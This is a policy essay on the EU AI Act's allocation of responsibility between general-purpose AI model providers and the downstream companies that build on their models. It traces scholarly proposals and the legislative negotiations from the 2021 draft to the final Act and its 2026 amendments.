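# The case for upstream accountability of general-purpose AI providers in the EU AI Act

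## Why the 2021 draft placed duties on companies that could not meet them

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers sit, amended the proposal and passed it in 2024. Much of the dispute in between concerned general-purpose AI models, which the Commission had left out. These models can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 was a prominent example at the time.

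The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London that works on data and AI policy, argued early on that the Act could not work without some contribution from model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models. So did Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, who wrote partly with Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS. Both the institute and Engler looked at the AI value chain, the sequence of organisations that develop, adapt, sell and use an AI system. In 2022 they reached much the same diagnosis but differed on the remedy. In their view, the Commission had put the burden on companies that build on someone else's model, and those companies could often neither inspect the model nor change it.

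### Product-safety law as the template

The European Commission modelled its draft on EU product-safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a machine must check it against legal requirements and declare that it conforms before selling it. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gave the manufacturer's role to the "provider", defined as anyone who developed an AI system, or had one developed, in order to sell it or put it into service under their own name. An organisation that used an AI system in its own work, such as an employer with a recruitment tool, was a "user". Legislators later replaced that confusing term with "deployer".

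The 2021 draft placed nearly all duties on the provider, and how extensive they were depended on the system's intended purpose. The Commission defined this as the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, that already needed outside certification under EU law, as many medical devices do. It was also high-risk if its purpose appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that included employment, access to education and critical infrastructure.

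Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system met the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider did this check itself. Deployers only had to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Outside the high-risk class, the draft banned a few practices and required some disclosures, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine.

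Under Article 28, an importer, distributor or deployer became a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose or made a "substantial modification", meaning any change that affected the system's compliance or the purpose for which it had been assessed. After rebranding, both companies had the full duties of a provider, whereas a change of purpose or a substantial modification released the original provider. Engler and Renda (2022) pointed out in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that the original provider also had some leeway to decide, in its own conformity assessment, which changes would count as substantial. It could therefore influence when its customers took over its duties.

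### How a model without a purpose escaped

Under the 2021 draft, a company that trained a language model and sold access to it was a provider, since it developed an AI system and put it on the market. But the demanding duties applied only to providers of high-risk systems, and whether a system was high-risk depended on the purpose its provider declared. A model that generates text on any subject has no such purpose, so its provider did not have to carry out a conformity assessment. If another company later turned the model into a tool for sorting job applicants, that company gave it a high-risk purpose and took on the duties.

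Engler and Renda concluded that developers of general-purpose models would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the rules, even though the Commission had not exempted them and a model sold expressly for recruitment would have been covered. A buyer who received the model itself would generally retrain it, which would probably count as a substantial modification. If the developer sold only access to the model, the sale would not trigger the Act.

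Engler and Renda also found a small gap in Article 28, which referred to changes made to systems that were already high-risk. On a strict reading, a company could sell a harmless system unaltered for a high-risk purpose without becoming a provider. They doubted that the Commission had intended this.

The Commission could have foreseen the larger problem. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, noted that OpenAI released GPT-3, which had no intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. They attributed the omission to path dependence, since the Commission had settled on its approach in a February 2020 White Paper and kept to it.

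Governments noticed the question of responsibility during the first months of negotiation. In its comments on the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), which were due by 26 October, Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier must remove or lower a risk. It also asked whether the parties could settle this by contract, and warned that all responsibility might then end up with the user.

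A month later, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which chaired the governments' talks, responded with a text that favoured the suppliers. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, added Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". Selling or using such a system would not, by itself, bring it under the Act. Anyone who used one for a purpose that the Act covered, sold it under their own name for such a purpose, or integrated it, "with or without modifying it", into a system with such a purpose would become the provider. An addition to Article 28 closed the gap that Engler and Renda later described.

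For model providers, only a sentence in recital 70a remained. Under it, they "should cooperate, as appropriate" with downstream companies, but recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. The exemption was also broad, because the presidency's description of a general-purpose system included "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition and translation. It could therefore cover a tool that performed only one function for many customers.

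Critics disagreed about how much Article 52a changed. In *Regulating AI in Europe*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2022) objected that it removed liability from the upstream provider and so "exculpates the large tech suppliers like Amazon, Google and Microsoft". Engler and Renda thought that it mostly spelled out what was already the case. Their reading describes the model providers' position more accurately, because those companies had no high-risk duties to lose. But the article did rule out any argument that those duties might apply to model providers, and it made clear who would carry them instead.

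### A small firm and a borrowed model

In a hypothetical example of this effect, a ten-person firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm has no language model of its own, so the tool sends each applicant's CV and the job description to a large company's model through an API, an interface that passes inputs to a model on its provider's servers and returns the outputs. The model returns a score with a short justification, and the tool sorts the applicants by score. Employers buy the tool under the firm's name.

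Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the tool is a high-risk system. The employers are its deployers. The firm is its provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, so Article 28 is not needed to make it one. The firm is also a downstream provider, a company that builds on someone else's model. The model provider has no duties for the tool, so Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the Commission's draft would apply to the firm.

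| What the firm must prove | What it can do | What it cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality: the training, validation and testing data are relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with a check for bias | Choose and check its own test CVs | The data on which the model provider trained the model |
| Accuracy: a level that suits recruitment, stated in the instructions and steady over the tool's life | Compare the scores with recruiters' own judgements | Updates that the model provider makes to the model |
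| Robustness: resistance to errors, to tampering with the training data and to inputs designed to mislead | Filter out CVs that contain hidden instructions | The model's own weaknesses, and any tampering during training |
| Risk management: the firm identifies foreseeable risks and reduces them as far as possible through design | Add checks around the model and warn employers | The design of the model |

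The firm can detect some kinds of discrimination by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the scores. But it cannot trace the cause in the training data, and it can only try to correct the problem through what it builds around the model.

Engler and Renda wrote that a developer who reaches a model only through an API is unlikely to make effective use of adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) or pruning (removing parts of the network). Such a developer, they wrote, cannot alter the model in other ways, with the possible exception of fine-tuning (further training on the developer's own data), which OpenAI was then starting to offer through its API. Engler and Renda also included red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, among the methods such a developer is unlikely to use effectively. That looks too strict,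 because a tester can also send hostile inputs through an API, though with less insight into why they succeed. API fees rise with the amount of data, so the large, regular tests that a high-risk system needs become expensive. Engler and Renda judged that in most cases it would be "very difficult, and at times functionally impossible" to build a high-risk product this way and comply.

Enforcement would have made the firm's position worse. Article 64 gave market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, full access to the training, validation and testing data that the provider used. Our ten-person firm could have handed over its test CVs and little else. If the tool failed the requirements, Article 21 obliged the firm to bring it into conformity, withdraw it or recall it. If the fault was inside the model, the firm would have had to switch to another company's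 model or take its product off the market.

### What Edwards added: a chain of hands

Edwards's paper for the Institute, published on 31 March 2022, is best known for the line "AI is not a dishwasher". The maker of a dishwasher knows best how to make it safe, so it makes sense to put most duties on the maker at the start. An AI product may behave differently with new data, uses and integrations, and several organisations may have contributed to it.

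Product law has long dealt with bought-in parts. A lift maker is responsible for the cables as well as the cabin, but it can test a cable and switch suppliers if the cable fails. Edwards argued that the last company in an AI value chain often can do neither. In her hypothetical example, an academic researcher publishes a new training method online for free, and a start-up uses it to offer machine learning as a service. A commercial cloud provider builds the resulting trained model into software that it rents out, and a government department uses that software to deliver a public service. Data for training and testing come from suppliers around the world.

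The system in this chain may become high-risk only at the last step, when the department puts it into service. The department may have no access to the model or the training data, no technical staff who could assess them, and no right under its licence to alter anything. Suppliers further up the chain can answer that they did not intend a high-risk use when they supplied their parts. Some of them have no continuing contract with one another, so the department may have nobody to send a request to.

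Edwards doubted that downstream companies could get what they needed to comply through contracts. A customer could in principle negotiate access to training data or the right to demand changes upstream, but she called it "highly unlikely" that a contract would include such rights, especially in a long supply chain. The large technology companies controlled the infrastructure, the data and the models, and smaller firms were coming to depend on them as they already did for cloud computing. She supported this argument about bargaining power with legal analysis and hypothetical cases. The Act was still a draft, so there could be no record of failed conformity assessments.

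### What Engler and Renda added: seven kinds of chain

Engler and Renda published their study with CEPS on 30 September 2022. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, funded it. They asked how often the Commission's picture of one provider and one user matched how companies do business, and sorted value chains into seven types by who writes the code, who supplies the data and who holds the trained model.

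The draft worked where one company controlled the whole system. A warehouse operator that builds its own system for assigning tasks to staff is both provider and deployer. If a vendor sells a finished facial recognition application that has a fixed purpose and that customers cannot alter, the vendor is clearly the provider and its customers are the deployers.

In other arrangements, the draft left it unclear who the provider was or assigned the role oddly. If a contractor built a custom fraud detector for a bank, the bank would be the provider instead of the contractor, although it might not fully understand what it had bought. When a product kept learning from a customer's data, it was unclear when the data had changed the product enough to shift the duties. The same question arose when several companies' systems were combined into one, or when one company fine-tuned a system that another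 had trained. If the fine-tuning company holds the trained model itself, it can test and modify it, and Engler and Renda found it more reasonable for that company to carry the provider's duties.

The hardest cases were those in which no one controlled the whole system. For example, some vendors sell American colleges the code for training a model that helps set tuition prices. Each college adds its own data, which the vendor never sees, so neither can fully evaluate or alter the resulting system. Engler and Renda found that general-purpose models could divide control in the same way, particularly when customers use them through an API. The CV-screening firm knows what its tool is for but cannot examine the underlying model, and the provider that understands the model may never learn that it is being used to rank job applicants.

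Engler and Renda derived the typology from examples of business practice and discussed it at two expert workshops. They described it as probably incomplete, and it does not show how common each arrangement was. It does establish that the problem had more than one source. Clearer definitions could settle who the provider is, but that provider would still need access to any model that ran on someone else's servers.

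### Risks that depend on the context of use

Neither paper concluded that the duties should simply move up to the model provider. Edwards thought it impossible to fully evaluate a general-purpose system's risk in the abstract, and pointed to disputes in Britain over Uber's use of facial recognition to verify its drivers' identity. Depending on how a company deploys it, such software can discriminate against workers of colour, who make up most of Uber's workforce. She wanted as much care over how companies fit such systems into existing processes as over how developers build them. Only the deployer can effectively put in place human oversight, one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

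Engler and Renda made the same point about model providers, arguing that customers use a general-purpose model in so many ways that even a responsible, well-funded developer could not foresee every use, let alone assess each one in advance.

In the recruitment example, the employer decides whether a low score means automatic rejection or a second look, and whether anyone reads the CVs at the bottom of the list. It may also hire warehouse staff using a tool that the firm tested on office jobs. The model provider has no control over these choices and would usually not hear about them.

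Engler and Renda asked separately at what stage a risk is easiest to detect and who is best placed to reduce it. The answers may point to different companies for a single product. Edwards concluded that model providers and deployers should share responsibility for conformity, while Engler and Renda put more trust in giving the downstream company information and, preferably, the model itself.

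## What Engler and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted model providers to do

Engler and Renda borrowed their test for who should carry a duty from Guido Calabresi, an American scholar of accident law. In 1970 Calabresi described the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the least cost. In AI, this is the company that can most effectively identify, assess and reduce a risk.

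The test gives a clear answer only when one company can do all of this. Suppose the ten-person recruitment firm finds that its tool marks down applicants who took a career break. The firm noticed because it has the CVs and knows what recruiters want, but only the model provider can retrain the model. Or the provider may learn from its own tests that the model misreads long documents, without knowing that anyone feeds it ten-page CVs. Only the firm can shorten them or have a person check the scores.

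Engler and Renda thought that duties should depend on several factors, including who knows the model best and who chooses the data that goes into the finished system, and that the companies had to share information. They did not work out an answer for each type of value chain. Engler later argued that the law should change who knows what, because a downstream company that holds the model can find most problems and act on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected model providers to keep their advantage in knowledge and resources, so it wanted the law to place duties on those providers.

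### Why Engler wanted the model to move

The Council had reversed its earlier position by the time Engler set out his remedy. In May 2022 its French presidency proposed safety requirements, including on risk management, data governance and accuracy, for providers whose general-purpose systems might end up in high-risk products. On 10 November, Engler (2022) wrote in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that this "won't really work".

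Engler's first reason was the variety of uses, which he and Renda had already stressed. Customers might use the same language model to search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and no provider can ensure that it will be effective and unbiased in each case. Careful design also cannot settle whether anyone should build a particular product. The duties would cover even models that customers used only for trivial purposes, such as fashion recommendations. Engler could not see how a company selling a model for any purpose would run a risk management system for it. He and Renda had also warned downstream companies not to rely on a model's conformity assessment, because it would not guarantee that their own products complied.

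Engler's alternative centres on the model object, the digital file that results from training. The file does not include the training data, but a company that holds it can inspect the model, remove parts of it, retrain it and run as many tests as its computers allow. A company with only API access can do little of this, and Engler and Renda noted that providers may limit the number of requests and charge for them.

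Engler therefore proposed that a provider who wants to sell a model for hiring, medicine, education, financial services or any other high-risk use should have to hand over the model object, along with documentation of the data and the training process. The downstream company could then test the model inside its finished product and would bear sole responsibility for that product, so regulators would deal with one company per product. The rule would have covered every pre-trained model in high-risk use, so legislators would not have needed to define "general-purpose AI". Engler recognised that providers might prefer to offer APIs, which let them keep charging for access and protect their intellectual property, but he did not think this justified letting them withhold the model for high-risk uses.

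This was stricter than what Engler and Renda had recommended six weeks earlier. They had advised against banning API access for high-risk uses, but wanted the Act to make clear that a company building a high-risk product on an API ran a serious risk of breaking the rules. Legislators could then require providers to collaborate with such companies, or encourage the sale of the model object as best practice. Collaboration would have to continue after the product went on sale, so that someone could monitor the model and intervene.

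They also suggested some softer commitments. Providers could document the uses they had in mind during design, name those they considered unsafe and recommend precautions. Under a voluntary code of conduct, providers would follow principles of trustworthy AI and explain how customers could do the same, as far as they could foresee the risks at that point. A voluntary code looks weak because Engler expected providers to have commercial reasons for keeping control. He and Renda left open whether the market would produce the necessary information or regulators would have to intervene.

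### The dispute over open-source release

Publishing a model for anyone to download is the most complete form of model transfer, and Engler did not want the Act to regulate it. The Council's text covered published models too. In *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (Brookings, 2022), Engler argued that the resulting legal liability would deter developers from releasing their models, which would give large companies more influence over the technology and leave the public knowing less about it.

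His most hopeful example was Bloom, a language model that supported 46 human languages. More than 900 researchers had developed it on a French government supercomputer. Outside researchers had also used open models to study bias, compare how reliably models write code and measure the carbon emissions from AI development.

Engler's Brookings article found serious problems with two exemptions in the Council's draft that might have helped open-source developers. One applied to models used only for research and development, but these developers mostly want people to build things with their work. The other applied to developers who banned misuse and managed to prevent it, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. Engler also feared that a company whose product had caused a disaster would try to shift the blame by suing the developers of the open model inside it.

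Engler wanted the Act to exempt only the release of a model. A company that used a published model to screen job applicants would still have had to comply. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed with him in an exchange that VentureBeat covered in *EU AI Act’s possible open-source regulation sparks Twitter debate*. She wrote that if documentation was one aim of the law, only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. She considered a ban on commercial products built on poorly documented models, but pointed out that this would not stop private individuals from downloading a model and flooding online spaces with abuse. Engler told VentureBeat that developers could still release their models outside the EU, and that a model that met every requirement could still be used to do harm.

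Engler's reply addresses misuse but not documentation, which his own remedy depends on. A company that downloads a model does not automatically get the training data. To take full responsibility for a hiring tool, the company needs documentation that only the original developer can supply.

### How far Engler's view moved in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT about three weeks after Engler's November article. In *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, which Brookings published on 21 February 2023, Engler was less insistent on model transfer and more open to duties on providers. He wrote that sharing the model "may be" the best case. As a compromise, providers could offer customers better ways to test a model, at a lower price or for free.

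Engler changed his mind more clearly about misuse, such as deepfakes, harassment and disinformation. In November he had written that no intervention at the model level could prevent it. In February he listed measures that might partly prevent it, including filtering the training data and suspending users who repeatedly make banned requests. He called risk management a reasonable requirement for commercial developers of the largest models. But he expected it to work about as well as content moderation, which catches only some of the banned material.

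For commercial products, Engler's February article still relied on sharing information with downstream companies and regulating the finished system. He still excluded open-source release. He also thought rules against misuse might fit better in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, than in the AI Act.

Engler turned to enforcement after Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. In Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, he supported Parliament's proposal to let national authorities demand trained models from the organisations they regulate, but he did not return to the idea of giving customers the model. He doubted that the system of notified bodies, the outside organisations that governments approve to assess high-risk systems, was worth the effort, and he preferred direct oversight by the authorities. The draft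 devoted 10 of its 85 articles to notified bodies and the authorities that approve them, yet by his reading it never strictly required a company to use one.

### The Institute's case for duties upstream

The several authors the Institute published on this question did not always agree. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wrote *The value chain of general-purpose AI* in their own names for its website in February 2023. They compared the two main ways of releasing a model. A provider that offers access through an API can set conditions, see how customers use the model and respond to misuse. A provider that publishes the model loses that control, but others can examine and change it. They wanted the same requirements on design, quality and reliability in both cases, with only the methods of compliance varying, arguing that different rules would distort the market.

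The fullest argument came in June, in Ian Brown's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023). Brown wrote for policymakers and regulators in the UK, which relies on existing regulators for each sector, so his paper offers a way of thinking about responsibility and no amendments to the EU's draft. It rests on four principles:

- **Transparency:** what information each company can provide so that others can identify and address risks.
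- **Incentivisation:** who has the best incentives to address a risk, and how regulators can create such incentives at low overall cost.
- **Efficacy:** who is in the best position to address the risk, which may be several companies together.
- **Accountability:** which responsibilities companies can assign by contract, and where contracts fall short.

Brown did not expect information alone to be enough. He cited interviews with 27 AI practitioners, who consistently acknowledged harms but almost always regarded addressing them as someone else's job, usually in another part of the production chain. On efficacy, he reasoned that when customers reach a model through an API, only the provider can change the model or its data. In his recruitment example, a software company fine-tunes a model through an API and sells the result to employers. Brown wanted the model provider to test for bias and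 publish the findings, and the software company to test again as it adapts the tool.

Brown found a precedent for duties high up the chain in *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York judgment. The court held that a car maker had to test the parts of its cars, since neither the buyer nor the local dealer had any real insight into how it made them. The case also fits Engler's argument, because the court expected Buick, which assembled the car, to test parts in its possession.

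A stronger argument in the Institute's publications was that many products depend on one model. Brown warned that a single error by the provider, for instance in the training data, could cause errors for all the companies that build on the model. Küspert and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 was already in more than 600 apps. Correcting a flaw once should cost far less than having hundreds of companies each discover it and work around it, so Calabresi's test favours holding the provider responsible. Some flaws, however, matter only in some uses. A bias against women's names matters to a CV-screening tool, but probably not to one that summarises repair manuals, so the civil society groups that Brown quoted overstated the case when they claimed that any failure in a model will be present in the downstream uses.

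Brown shared Edwards's doubt that small firms could get such flaws corrected through contracts. He suggested that regulators issue guidance on contracts, as Japan's government had done.

### What the Institute asked for in October 2023

While Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text, the Ada Lovelace Institute called on them in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) to adopt Article 28b in full and add to it. Article 28b was Parliament's set of duties for providers of foundation models.

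Providers would have to notify regulators when they began a large training run, and disclose how much computing power they used and the results of their capability tests. Regulators could then prepare for a powerful model before it reached the market.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted every foundation model to pass an assessment by a notified body before sale. Notified bodies were part of the system that Engler thought hardly worth building. The Institute compared these models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States and wanted developers to prove that their models were safe. It argued that independent audits are consistently better than a company's own checks or checks by an auditor it hires. The two studies it cited are about financial auditing and business misconduct, so they are indirect evidence about AI. The Institute acknowledged that regulators might lack the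 expertise at first and would need outside help.

The Institute then asked for staged release through "structured access", which limits how others can use, modify and reproduce a model. Regulators could watch how a model affected a small number of people and postpone or block its full release if serious problems appeared. The Institute noted that OpenAI had done the opposite with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users while still in testing. Providers with an API would also have to give users an easy way to report serious risks, and companies would have to tell people which model a product used.

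The Ada Lovelace Institute opposed a general exemption for open-source models. It argued that companies often publish software for commercial reasons, as Google did with its Android operating system, and that an exemption could leave small firms that adapt a published model responsible for all of the compliance work. It suggested that the AI Office, a proposed EU regulator, could grant partial exemptions to models built for public benefit. Four months earlier, Brown had been much more doubtful about imposing duties on the online distribution of open-source AI. He argued that developers could continue their work in other countries, that the techniques and data already circulated freely, and that restrictions would slow research, including research on preventing harm. He recalled that the United States and its allies had failed to control the spread of encryption software in the 1980s and 1990s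 for similar reasons.

The Institute's last demand was that model providers should not be able to avoid their duties with a disclaimer. The Council's text appeared to let them do so by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions. The Institute objected that this would release a well-resourced provider and leave the duties with a company that could not fulfil them. Engler and Renda had also wanted providers to name the uses they did not endorse, but as information for customers.

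### Where the remedies conflict

Model transfer makes misuse harder to control, because a provider that has handed over a copy can no longer monitor that copy or cut off access to it. Engler conceded that his proposal would do nothing against misuse and would probably make it "mildly worse". Selling a model to one recruitment firm exposes it much less than publishing it does, but each new holder adds another place it can leak from. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and by Brown's account open-source developers quickly built new applications on it.

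A small firm may also be unable to use what it receives. Küspert and colleagues pointed out that the cost of computing power can prevent a company from loading a model at all. If the ten-person firm took full responsibility for a model it could not run, it would be no better off than under the 2021 draft. Engler thought the stakes in high-risk uses were too great for companies to rely on systems they did not fully understand. This implies, though he did not say so, that some small firms would have to stay out of these markets.

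Neither API access nor transferring the model is clearly better when a model needs correcting. A provider can fix a model behind an API once for all its customers, but the change may break their products. The Ada Lovelace Institute quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, warning of this risk. A transferred model stays the same after the downstream company tests it, which suits a conformity assessment, but its flaws remain until each customer installs a correction.

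The Institute's remedy faces the objection Engler raised against the Council. An assessor can check whether a model treats men's and women's names differently, but not whether its scores will pick out good warehouse staff for a particular employer. Brown accepted that some duties must stay with the organisation that uses the system in a specific context, and the Institute wanted further checks after release. Upstream testing is still useful within those limits, because a firm that learns of a bias before it builds its tool can choose another model.

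The two sides disagree most about access. Under Engler's plan, the recruitment firm needs to inspect and alter the model, which structured access is meant to restrict. Some compromise is possible. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the restrictions "at least until" regulators understood the models better, with deeper access for auditors and approved researchers in the meantime. Engler's middle option, cheaper and fuller testing through an API, would help downstream companies during that period. But the firm still couldn't repair the model itself, so by Engler's reasoning it couldn't bear full responsibility. If the law lets providers keep their models on their own servers, it has to leave some responsibility with them.

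## How duties on model providers were written into the Act

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian draft within five months. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced the exemption in Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c, which set out the first duties for providers of general-purpose AI. Legislators rewrote those duties several times before reaching agreement in December 2023.

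### The French proposal and the Council's position

The French text covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. A text generator would have qualified, since a customer could use it to rank job applicants. Its provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where those requirements referred to an intended purpose, the provider would have had to consider possible high-risk uses instead, so a system would no longer have been exempt for lack of a declared purpose. The provider would have assessed its own compliance. It would also have had to give companies that built high-risk products on the system the information they needed, while protecting trade secrets.

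The duties applied to open-source systems, but not to small and medium-sized companies. Larger providers could also avoid them under Article 4c by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that detected "statistically significant trends of market misuse" had to take measures against the misuse.

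Williams collected reactions for the New Statesman in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*. Lilian Edwards called the proposal "a big improvement" but warned that its protection for trade secrets could leave almost nothing of the duty to provide information. She also noted that it left out human oversight, which model providers would find extremely hard to ensure and downstream companies could do little about on their own. Brando Benifei, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, wanted general-purpose systems to meet all its requirements and objected to the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller companies.

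Industry thought the proposal went too far. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, told Williams that most customers would not use these systems for high-risk purposes. She cited estimates that assessing a single piece of AI software would cost €100,000 to €300,000.

The Czech presidency then weakened the duties. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), model providers would have had no specific requirements to meet until an implementing act set out how some of the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose AI. Implementing acts are secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under the control of member states. Before adopting one, the Commission would have had to consult, assess the impact and consider what was technically feasible. The *General approach* also kept Article 4c.

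The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved this version on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, complained that regulating general-purpose AI so broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament tied its duties to the model itself, whether or not anyone might use it for a high-risk purpose. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, from the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, quotes the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

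Article 28b, which Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before they released a model. They had to check their training data and reach suitable levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity. They also had to write documentation to help downstream companies comply, and register the model in an EU database. The same duties applied to open-source models, and the article had no equivalent of Article 4c. The law firm Fieldfisher judged in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the May 2023 version had been in force.

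Two months before the vote, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published a brief with more than 50 signatories. It argued that downstream companies cannot effectively reduce the risks that come with a model, so the law had to cover development as well. The brief also called on legislators to stop developers from using a disclaimer to avoid responsibility.

Parliament's text also required companies that build high-risk systems to sign written agreements with their suppliers on information and technical access. Unfair terms that a larger supplier imposed on a small company would not have been binding, which would have helped with the unequal bargaining power that Edwards had described. Only the requirement for written agreements survived the negotiations.

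### Self-regulation and the December agreement

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Developers would publish model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. France had written the first duties only eighteen months earlier, but by then it had a prominent model provider of its own, Mistral AI. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also lists Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach.

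Spain held the Council presidency and had to find a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (28 November 2023) contains its draft, which combined duties for all general-purpose models with stricter ones for models with systemic risk. All providers would have had to evaluate and document their models. The stricter duties would have applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it had at least 10,000 business users in the EU. The presidency described the obligations as "very limited" and proposed codes of practice as a way to comply.

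The Spanish draft also kept part of the Council's position. If customers could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet requirements set by implementing acts. The final Act contains no such duty.

Negotiators were still discussing open-source models two days before the deal. A draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), would have exempted these models from most of the rules if their developers published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The duties on copyright, summarising training data and systemic risk would still have applied.

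Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. They lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, which brought more models into the stricter class, but they required evaluations only from providers of models in that class.

Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* that the rules on models were drawn up hastily in the last weeks of the talks. After the political agreement, a recital was added in technical meetings under which a company that fine-tunes a model can take on a model provider's duties for the changes it makes. Throughout the negotiations, European companies had heard that the rules would cover only firms such as OpenAI, Mistral and Google's DeepMind.

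### Documents for regulators and for downstream companies

The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of its training content, and prepare two sets of documents.

Regulators can request the first set of documentation, which describes the model, how the provider trained and tested it, and the results of its evaluation. The law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Obligations on GPAI providers*, also lists the computing resources, training time and energy consumption. These details come from Annex XI, along with the provider's methods for detecting bias in the data.

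The second set of documentation is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and size, acceptable uses and the tools needed to integrate it. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated the data.

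Annex XII does not list test results or methods for detecting bias. The ten-person recruitment firm would therefore learn what kind of data went into its model, but no item in the annex would entitle it to the results of a test on men's and women's names. It would have to argue that it cannot comply with the Act without those results. The provider could reply that the duty to share information also protects its trade secrets.

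Providers do not have to prepare either set of documents if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It comes close to what Engler wanted, but it does not settle Emily Bender's objection about documentation, because a firm that downloads an exempt model may have only the public summary to tell it about the training data.

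### Safety duties for models with systemic risk

The Act's main safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Article 51 bases this class on "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can add models below it. One criterion for adding a model is its number of business users, which the Spanish draft would have made a threshold.

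Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the extra duties in Article 55:

- evaluating the model, including by deliberately trying to make it fail
- assessing and reducing systemic risks
- monitoring, reporting and addressing serious incidents
- protecting the model against cyberattacks.

These duties apply no matter who later uses the model, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted. But they concern society-wide risks, and a model that unfairly ranks some job applicants lower may not pose such a risk. The Act also does not require a notified body to approve the model before release.

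Article 56 requires the AI Office, the new regulator within the Commission, to encourage codes of practice that detail these duties and those in Article 53. Following a code is voluntary, but providers can use one to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission how else they comply.

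*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act. According to one of its recitals, codes have only "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity.

### Cooperation along the chain and the disclaimer

Article 25 replaced Article 28 of the 2021 draft and added duties to cooperate. Its second paragraph applies when one company turns another's finished system into a high-risk one. For example, if an employer starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider must help the employer comply.

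The 2026 amendments specified what this help includes. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 25*, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give "targeted technical access" for purposes such as testing. None of these duties apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

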